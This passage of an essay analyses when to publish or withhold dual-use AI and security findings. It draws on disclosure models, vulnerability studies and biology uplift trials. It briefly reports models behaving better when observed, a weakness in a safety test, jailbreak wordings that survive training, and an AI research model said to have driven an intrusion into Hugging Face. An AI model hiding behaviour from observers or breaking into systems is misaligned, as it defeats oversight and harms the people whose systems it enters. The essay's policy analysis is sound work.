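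A 2003 dispute about locks shows what happens when a flaw is expensive to fix. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a flaw in the master-key locks used in many apartment buildings, offices and hotels. It let someone with a single ordinary key derive the master key. He wrote that no simple countermeasure was completely effective, short of replacing the system with one that had no master key. Owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand and give up the convenience of a master key. Locksmiths accused Blaze of being irresponsible. Publishing flaws was normal in his field, but that practice had developed around flaws that a vendor can patch remotely. An owner with valuable things to protect could act on his warning, but most tenants could do very little.

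For some knowledge the defensive benefit is close to nothing. The plans for a uranium centrifuge would not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to protect people less in AI than in software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone with artificial speech, relying on people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful and ingrained, and nobody can patch it. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could require companies to monitor calls, pay for a lot of computing and put up with false alarms about ordinary conversations. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When the team behind Grover, a fake-news generator, ran its articles through their own detector, the ones that got past it were harder to detect afterwards, unless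 the team trained the detector on many of the new articles.

Defenders may not need the published paper, because many of the defences would have to be built by large platforms such as Facebook, which employ enough AI researchers to make some of these discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

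Shevlane and Dafoe's examples are mostly of research that creates a capability, such as generating text or voices, but safety findings vary more. The apology rule, for example, is much like a software flaw. A company that hosts its own model can repair a weakness for all its users, but it can't repair copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Their framework also covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, could justify releasing something that on balance helps attackers.

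### Whether to count what other people publish

Shevlane and Dafoe want a researcher deciding whether to publish a risky paper to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would exclude two arguments researchers sometimes use to defend such a paper, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that the paper adds only a little to what is already in print.

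Suppose ten groups have the same harmful result, and each publishes because it expects the other nine to publish anyway. They will all be right about the others, although the result might have stayed private if all ten had held back. Small contributions can also add up. If attackers have a 5% chance of carrying out some attack and each of ten papers adds three percentage points, every author can truthfully say that their paper changed little, but the chance has risen to 35%. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing the line of research that a paper belongs to. For example, some people thought OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 would be of little use for propaganda because its output was hard to steer, but later research soon began to remove that limitation.

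This seems to conflict with an idea that has become standard in debates about open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. If a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, that alone doesn't show a marginal risk, because the same information may be on the internet already. Their assessment has six steps, which they applied to two kinds of misuse:

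| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping already made such images possible |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, and companies pay people to report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
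| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models for this | Many images, real victims, and much less skill needed |
| Ease of new defences | AI can help defenders to find flaws too | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will remain in use |

They judged the marginal risk low for the software flaws and considerable for the images, although the models are equally open in both cases. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and depended on what models could do then. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies were not enough to show an added risk, though their conclusions could still be right. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports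 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release can miss later harm, because users can fine-tune a model (train it further) in ways that weaken its safeguards.

The conflict with Shevlane and Dafoe is smaller if we separate findings that are already public from those that might become public. A researcher who ignores papers that attackers have already read will overestimate what withholding her own findings could achieve. But what her colleagues publish next year depends partly on what they and she agree to do. Excluding what others might publish is hardest to defend when the other publisher is a company or a foreign laboratory that would never join such an agreement. In that case, withholding a finding may keep it from defenders without stopping anyone else from releasing it.

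Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework alone isn't enough to decide on a release. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding, and it can't be used to assess kinds of harm nobody has thought of yet.

### How a deadline can produce a patch

The availability of a solution, which Shevlane and Dafoe take as given, depends partly on whether someone has a reason to produce one. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model disclosure with a protected period, during which the vendor can release a patch before the flaw becomes public. The length of this period affects how fast the vendor works and how good the patch is, so a public body that sets the length can influence both.

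Here is a simplified version of the mechanism, with invented numbers. A patch costs the vendor 3,600/t units if it takes t days, because hurried work is expensive. While the flaw is secret, customers lose 1 unit a day to the few attackers who have found it, and the vendor bears a quarter of this through lost business. Left alone, the vendor minimises 3,600/t + t/4 and patches on day 120. The total cost to everyone is 3,600/t + t, which is lowest if the vendor patches on day 60. Patching then would reduce the total from 150 to 120.

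Now suppose the finder will publish the flaw on day 60, after which customers would lose 10 units a day. On day 60, the vendor could save about 1 unit by delaying the patch another day, but this would cost it 2.5 units in lost business. It therefore patches on time, and no customer faces a public flaw without a fix. The threat works only if publication would increase customers' losses enough. If it raised them to only 2 units a day, the vendor would wait until about day 85, and attackers would have about 25 days to use the published flaw.

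A disclosure deadline works only if a vendor can fix the problem and suffers if it doesn't. A company that sells access to an AI model probably meets both conditions. Volunteers who maintain a free safety test might lose little by missing the deadline. If no single vendor can fix the problem, as with models' tendency to behave better under observation, the deadline only determines when attackers find out.

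*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds users' decisions, in a game between vendors, users and a hacker. The vendor discloses a flaw by issuing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for flaws that have no fix yet. This makes sense because a hacker who can search easily may well find the flaw anyway, so secrecy does little to protect users. If searching is hard, the update may point him to a flaw he would have missed, which exposes anyone who hasn't installed it.

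### Who is slowed down by withholding

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies similar reasoning to open weights. A laboratory with a model useful for both attack and defence can keep it under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before a public release, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a competitor's model. Opportunists use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are many separate organisations, often without the money or contacts to find a substitute.

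He assumes that a group's chance of obtaining an adequate substitute stays constant over time. If the rate is λ per year, the probability that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. An immediate release gives everyone access. What it adds for a group is therefore q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the capability is to that group. After one year, with q = 1 for everyone, the results are:

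| Group | Rate per year | Would have a substitute anyway | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunists with no other route | about 0 | about 0 | nearly 1.0 |

Release therefore adds more for defenders than for the sophisticated adversaries whom restriction is usually meant to stop. The difference shrinks if the model is more useful for attack than for defense. In Commey's baseline, the direct usefulness is 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. The difference would reverse if adversaries' rate were 0.2 and defenders' were 1.5, because release would then add 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

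Even the baseline figures don't by themselves favour release, because they measure how much capability each group gains and not what it does with it. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. Release then comes out ahead by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. But opportunists gain almost a full unit, and if they cause about 11% as much harm with it as sophisticated adversaries would, the advantage is gone, even before counting the fact that nobody can recall published weights. This sum also omits benefits of release such as privacy and competition, which Commey includes in his full model.

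The case for release is stronger when a dangerous adversary already has a substitute. Restriction can't take that substitute away and may leave defenders worse equipped. Commey describes a similar case from July 2026, in which an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands. This delayed the team during a live incident, and it finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. However, OpenAI's investigation found that one of its own internal research models was the main driver of the intrusion, so the case doesn't show that publishing weights would have prevented it.

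### The chance that a head start works

Giving defenders the model first seems to avoid the dilemma, but it helps only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability that defenders deploy in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The probability that adversaries still have nothing at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives

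P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the defenders' chance of winning the race with no time limit, and the term in brackets is the chance that either side wins before the window closes. Suppose the defenders are slow (μ = 0.5), the adversaries are fast (λ = 4), and the window is one year. The fraction is 0.5/4.5 = 0.111 and the bracket is 1 − e^(−4.5) = 0.989, so P is about 0.110, which matches the value Commey reports from his Proposition 5. A longer window would hardly help, because the defenders would win only one time in nine even if it were infinite. With his baseline rates, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the defenders win within a one-year window about 70% of the time.

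The formula also applies to coordinated disclosure of a safety finding. Suppose, with invented rates, that the maintainers of the flawed test need a month on average to correct it and attackers need a year to notice the flaw. A 90-day window then gives the maintainers about an 89% chance of finishing first. If the finding is instead a weakness in the models themselves that takes two years on average to remove, the chance falls to about 10%. The formula leaves out some failures, such as leaks from the selected recipients and fixes that don't work.

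### How far Commey's results depend on his assumptions

At his baseline settings, Commey finds that the best policy is to give defenders a 1.72-year head start, narrowly ahead of an immediate release with safeguards. He warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed. He also tests 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. Releasing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

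These percentages depend on which combinations of inputs Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower input ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded weights were best in 33.4%. Within the original ranges, controlled access's share rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2% where it was highest. The benefits of openness and the losses that controlled systems might suffer affected the ranking at least as much as how fast adversaries found substitutes. Commey says that the rates are illustrative and that nobody has measured them. Estimates of how many months open models trail closed ones can't be used to get these rates, because a particular attacker may need much more or less time to get something usable.

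The model is therefore more useful for choosing questions than for choosing a policy. Most of those questions apply to findings as well as weights: who would get this anyway, how soon, and who could use it only because of the publication? But a finding is usually harder to use than a finished model. The opportunists' gain is nearly 1.0 only if they can use what they download, and a novice who reads about the apology rule may be unable to use it. For a finding, we should multiply each group's gain by its chance of being able to apply the finding, as in the table of novices and experts. The comparison with hosted access also applies poorly to findings, because a journal can't monitor what readers do with a paper the way a company can monitor what customers do with its model.

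Commey's rates include releases by competitors, which Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude when the competitors are other researchers. Suppose that other groups' publications contributed 0.5 to each group's yearly rate. Excluding that contribution would raise the calculated gain from release after a year from 0.39 to 0.64 for sophisticated adversaries and from 0.50 to 0.82 for defenders, even though nothing about the model had changed.

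### When several groups decide separately

These models have a single decision-maker, but several groups often hold the same result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that in this situation well-meaning groups will publish too much if each follows its own judgement. Suppose that a result is harmful on balance and each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, this is about 27% with three groups, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty.

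None of these groups needs to be selfish or careless, and each is right nine times out of ten. But the most optimistic group decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the goods. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite. According to the paper, it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

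The 65% figure depends on the groups' errors being independent. Groups that read the same papers and share the same assumptions will often make the same errors. If every group always made the same judgement, the chance of a wrong publication would be 10%, however many groups there were.

Discussion among the groups could help, though in some cases telling the others about the finding is itself the disclosure in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a group should estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that its first estimate was the most favourable of any group's, which raises the threshold for publishing. In one of their examples, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, a group should publish only if its first estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two groups, and 1 when there are four. A group can make this adjustment without contacting anyone, but it has to guess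 how many others have the same result, because those who haven't published may have decided against it or may never have found it.

Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose that a result is useful and each of ten reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any one of them can block it, the chance that it is blocked is again 65%. The paper compares this to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. A majority vote would do much better in both cases. With independent errors, the chance that six or more of ten people make the same mistake is about 0.015%, although shared assumptions would raise this figure too.

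*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* proposes that people become less willing to publish, or to block publication, on their own judgement alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the original paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support this principle. The objection is compatible with the mathematics, because acting alone does damage only when the result is harmful. Suppose there are 100 disputed findings, 90 useful and 10 harmful, and ten groups that each independently misjudge a finding 10% of the time. If any group can publish, nearly all of the useful findings come out, along with six or seven of the harmful ones. If any group can veto, almost no harmful findings come out, but about 59 useful ones stay hidden. The veto is then the better rule only if the average harmful finding does more than nine times as much damage as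 the average useful one does good.

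## What followed disclosure and delay in the record

Most of the quantities in these models are guesses. Researchers could measure some of them for software flaws because antivirus products and network monitors log millions of attacks, and public databases record the date each flaw became known. But nobody chooses at random which flaws to publish and which to keep secret, so these logs are better evidence of what followed a disclosure than of what it caused.

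### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company with a record of about 300 million files downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008. They started with flaws that were already public and found the malicious files that Symantec's products had since linked to them. Then they searched the download record for those files before each flaw's disclosure date. A match meant that somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

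"Before We Knew It" (2012) identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 with no previously reported zero-day attacks. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

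Some attackers already knew about each of the 18 flaws before it was published, but there were far more attacks afterward. This weakens the argument that publication does no harm because attackers already know. Price made the same objection about Hobbs and the locks.

The size of the increase is less reliable. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before the disclosure date and antivirus detections after it. The download record missed attacks hidden in documents and files that change slightly with each copy, so it probably understates the early attacks. A thousandfold increase can also mean little harm if it starts from very few computers. Starting from three, it reaches only 3,000, whereas the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines through one of these flaws before anyone detected it.

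The cause of the increase is also uncertain. Vendors usually release a patch on the day of disclosure or soon after, and attackers can work out a flaw by studying its patch, so the patch rather than the announcement may have caused some of the increase. Attackers also time their attacks around disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras report that the file used in a 2011 attack on the security company RSA went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently because the attackers wanted to use it while it still worked. All 18 flaws in the study were already under attack before disclosure, so it provides little evidence about flaws that no attacker had found.

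An older study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), found a different pattern. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, but when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had known about, attacks jumped and then declined gradually. The jump supports the idea that a patch informs attackers as well as users. The fall after publication is hard to reconcile with Symantec's data, and the difference in counting methods seems too small to explain a factor of 100,000. The studies cover different years and kinds of evidence, and neither pattern will necessarily hold for a new flaw.

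### Whether publication makes vendors patch sooner

The usual argument for publishing a software flaw is that it forces the vendor to act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT/CC, which passes reports of flaws to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. It found that disclosure speeds up patches. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner.

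These results support the optimal-delay model's assumption that a vendor works faster under threat of publication, but they are observational. Vendors patch severe flaws faster anyway, so if people also publish severe flaws sooner, a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of severity to disclosure. The researchers did look at severity, but a database can't record everything that makes a flaw urgent or easy to fix. They also found that vendors responded more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the report, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts and supplied useful analysis. A private warning sent through an organisation the vendor trusts might therefore achieve part of the speed-up.

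Whether getting a patch 29 days sooner helps users depends on how many attacks they face before it arrives. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw and 31 days to patch a public one. Instant disclosure then reduces the total number of attacks only if the daily number rises by a factor of less than about 1.9 (60/31). The smallest increase in Symantec's data was a factor of 2. This comparison is rough, because Symantec's figures include attacks after the patch and I made up the 60 days, but it suggests that a private warning with a deadline will often be better than instant publication. The calculation would change if some users could protect themselves without a patch.

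A patch also protects only the people who install it. Some researchers publish exploit code, a working program that uses the flaw, partly to push users to patch. SC Magazine reported on a study that found no such benefit. Users patched marginally more often when the exploit code came out after the patch than before it, and even then they had fixed only about half of the cases after three months and 71% after a year. Attackers exploited flaws with published code 15 times more often than flaws without it.

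When exploit code comes out before a patch, attackers gain a 98-day advantage over defenders, according to research described in Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*. *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, also from Help Net Security, urges caution about such findings because exploit code may help antivirus companies detect attacks that were happening anyway. People who write exploit code also probably choose the same serious flaws that attackers would. Even if only part of the fifteenfold difference is causal, though, the code seems to add danger without getting users to patch faster. For AI safety findings, this supports separating the description of a weakness from the working material that exploits it.

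### Full and limited disclosure compared

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws that finders had announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws they had first reported privately to vendors or security companies (limited disclosure). It used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for patterns that match known attacks. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008), which appears to use the same data.

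Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms. It also raised the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of 960 clients of a security company, found a slight decrease in the total.

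*Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), a post on an LSE blog, argues that attackers give up when attacks stop working, so the earlier end of attacks under full disclosure suggests that countermeasures are also in place sooner. The post doesn't conclude that limited disclosure is better. It adds that weaker, poorer or less sophisticated parts of the population may bear more of the harm.

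Full disclosure could do more damage even with the same number of alerts, because an alert records an attempt whether or not it succeeds, and an attempt is more likely to succeed before a firm has any countermeasure. The data might also exaggerate how much earlier the attacks began. An intrusion detection system can't raise an alert for a flaw until someone has given it a pattern to look for, and full disclosure may lead to earlier patterns. Finders also chose how to disclose each flaw. Mitra and Ransbotham added details of each flaw from a public database, according to Bhattacharya's course summary of the paper, but finders may have had reasons that no database contains.

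Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported more flaws overall, a result that has become more important since. They suggest that attackers may concentrate on busy periods, when defenders have to divide their attention.

### The 90-day deadline when AI systems find the flaws

Coordinated disclosure needs a time limit, or a vendor could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. The best-known limit is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software. The team reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after 90 days if the vendor hasn't released a patch. If the vendor releases one in time, the team normally waits 30 days after the release to publish the details, so that users can install the patch.

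This timetable suits a world where skilled people find flaws one at a time. AI systems now find them in large numbers, and none of the studies above covers that situation. A fixed deadline becomes hard to meet partly because reports can arrive faster than maintainers can fix the flaws. Suppose the maintainers of a free program can fix two flaws a week but receive three reports. Their backlog grows by one flaw a week. If they work in order of arrival, a report that arrives after 26 weeks has 26 others ahead of it and waits 13 weeks, or about 90 days. Every later report misses the deadline, and the finder must either publish a flaw that has no patch or wait longer than the rule allows. Doubling the deadline to 180 days only postpones the problem by another half year.

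Long deadlines also become riskier if other people are running similar searches. If someone else would need a year on average to find the same flaw, the chance that they find it within 90 days is about 22%. If AI systems cut that average to two months, the chance is about 77%. A longer deadline allows more time to clear the backlog but makes rediscovery more likely, so no single deadline can solve both problems.

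Sorting the reports by severity would help more than changing the deadline. If one report in five is serious, the maintainers receive 0.6 serious reports a week and can fix nearly all of them in time by taking them first. Sorting takes work, but finders can make it easier by checking that a flaw is real and sending a proposed patch. AI systems could also help maintainers fix more flaws. If maintainers could fix four a week instead of two, the backlog in this example would disappear.

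More patches also mean more work for users, who were already struggling. A typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms, according to a 2011 source that Bilge and Dumitras cite. If AI systems help attackers work out flaws from patches faster, the extra 30 days for installation will protect fewer people.

### How long a withheld AI capability stays out of reach

Withholding a whole model, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, limits access to its capabilities only until someone else releases a model that can do the same things. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

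Four months is about 120 days, the time Project Zero allows for one patch to be developed and installed. A developer that used the whole lag to warn software vendors could therefore get through about one round of repairs. Suppose defenders need six months on average to put some protection in place, and those who haven't yet finished do so at a constant rate. About 49% would finish within four months and 69% within seven. Withholding the model would help those defenders, but the rest would still be exposed when an equivalent open model appeared. A developer can gain some time by starting the protective work before it announces the model.

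The lag doesn't delay every attacker or every task equally. Commey focuses on when someone can use a substitute that is adequate for a particular purpose. One model might replace another for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. An attacker who downloads a very large model may lack the computers to run it, which makes the effective delay longer than the lag. The delay is shorter than the lag for an attacker who steals the closed model's weights.

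Withholding might also change the lag. Developers can build a rival model by distillation, which means training it on an existing model's answers. This is harder if outsiders can't query the existing model, so a fully withheld model might take longer to match than one that is for sale. But competitors who hear that a capability exists learn that it is worth trying to build.

Neither estimate measures how fast a safety finding spreads. Matching a model takes a lot of computing, but a competent reader can understand many findings in an afternoon, and a leaked finding could reach attackers the same day. A finding can also stay private for years if nobody else asks the same question, even while dozens of laboratories release comparable models. The apology rule in the flawed safety test could go unnoticed that long if nobody reads the answers. The lag is more relevant to findings about a withheld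 model, because outsiders may be able to repeat the experiment once they have an open model with similar abilities. They might find the same weakness, or find that the open model doesn't have it.

### Weaknesses without a complete fix

The software studies mostly concern flaws that a vendor can remove, but many weaknesses of AI models are harder to remove. Even after a developer trains a model to refuse a known type of harmful request, someone may find a wording that works. Adding filters or suspending suspicious accounts makes misuse harder but not impossible.

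How far the results carry over depends partly on whether countermeasures end the attacks. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, full disclosure left the total number of attacks unchanged because attacks both started and ended sooner. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month for six months. If disclosure makes them start and stop two months earlier, the total is still 600. If no countermeasure ever stops them, starting two months earlier adds 200 attempts. A weakness that developers can only partly fix would fall between these cases.

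A private warning is also less useful when no fix is coming, because it doesn't reach customers who could protect themselves. A hospital that knew a model behaved worse when unobserved could keep it away from patient records without waiting for the developer.

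## Experiments on how much information adds to the danger

The main weakness of the software records is that finders chose which flaws to publish, and more data would not fix this. Experimenters avoid the problem by choosing at random who gets the information.

### What a fair test would compare

Testing whether the researcher's paper helps attackers would require giving it to a random half of a group of attackers and letting everyone use whatever they could already find. The difference between the two halves' success rates would be the marginal risk of publishing. Suppose 30% of people manage some task with the paper, 25% with a search engine and 2% with nothing. The paper adds 5 percentage points, but an experiment that compared the paper with nothing would put the gain at 28.

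The closest experiments are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. Researchers can't recruit real attackers or let them succeed, so they use volunteers and harmless tasks. These studies test an AI system rather than a single publication, and the system gives far more help than one paper because it finds facts, explains them and answers follow-up questions. If that barely helps a group of people, one more paper probably won't help them much either, unless it contains something the system doesn't know.

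A direct experiment would be fairly easy for the flawed safety test. Half the volunteers could read about the apology rule, and then all of them could try to pick out the weakest of twenty models, using harmless requests that the models are supposed to refuse. The uplift studies below are all much harder to run because they concern biology, where the possible harm is greatest.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

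*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

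The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. That difference was just short of statistical significance, but became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the people who attended nearly every session.

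So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success as statistically significant. They therefore pooled all five tasks using a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would complete a task without AI, this estimate implies that about 14% would with it, though anything from 7% to 26% is compatible with the data. The results are therefore compatible with no effect, but they make a fivefold or tenfold increase unlikely, at least for similar people and models.

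AI seems to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This matters if an attacker has more than eight weeks, since someone who gets further may eventually finish.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 forecasters with strong records to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 people in the AI group, but only four completed them. A colleague who says that a paper would help an attacker is making the same sort of forecast, usually with less information.

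### Having the answer and being able to use it

Computer-based tests had suggested that AI might help novices a great deal. One of the people who ran the trial wrote in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial was meant to find out whether a beginner could use that ability to get results in the lab.

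In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult computer-based biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

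The two trials used similar models from the same year, so the difference in their results is probably due in large part to the tasks. A person can copy a correct answer into a form without understanding it, but handling cells for several weeks takes practice. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

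Even in on-screen tasks, people didn't get everything they could from the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help.

One result in Zhang and colleagues' study comes close to testing the effect of publishing a paper. For one of the eight sets, a virology design problem, they gave both groups the published paper that describes the underlying method. This was the only set on which AI did not improve scores. The group without AI scored 0.58 and the group with AI scored 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI would have helped with searching for the paper, but supplying it made the search unnecessary.

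Every participant had the paper, so the experiment can't show how much the paper helped or whether it helped as much as the AI. The participants were also missing part of the instructions by mistake, and the models sometimes refused to answer. A proper test would need four groups: paper only, AI only, both and neither. If the group with only AI did as well as the group with both, withholding such a paper would achieve little, because attackers could get the same help from a model. As models improve, this comparison will matter more for judging what attackers would have had without the paper.

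### Later models and more skilled people

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, when the models were already out of date. A reanalysis suggests that this matters, because the models had often given wrong advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports this finding, which comes from an examination of the participants' conversations with the models by researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem on the task that required choosing pieces of DNA, where people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

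Some of the novices may therefore have failed because they carefully followed bad instructions, not because they were clumsy. Better models would remove that obstacle even if the novices were no more skilled. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, but they did not measure whether people succeed with it. Nobody seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models.

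In trials on paper, a finding of no significant benefit can quickly go out of date. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the earlier trials. A randomized exercise with 15 teams in 2024 found no significant benefit from adding AI to web access, and neither did an Anthropic trial with 30 experts that year. A year later, a trial of two newer Anthropic models found improvements of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. These studies are small and differ in design, so the numbers don't form a reliable trend.

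GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which METR also published, recommends repeating such trials about every six months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world. Hong and colleagues' trial could overestimate it because they simplified some of the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It could also underestimate the effect, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and weren't allowed to study at home.

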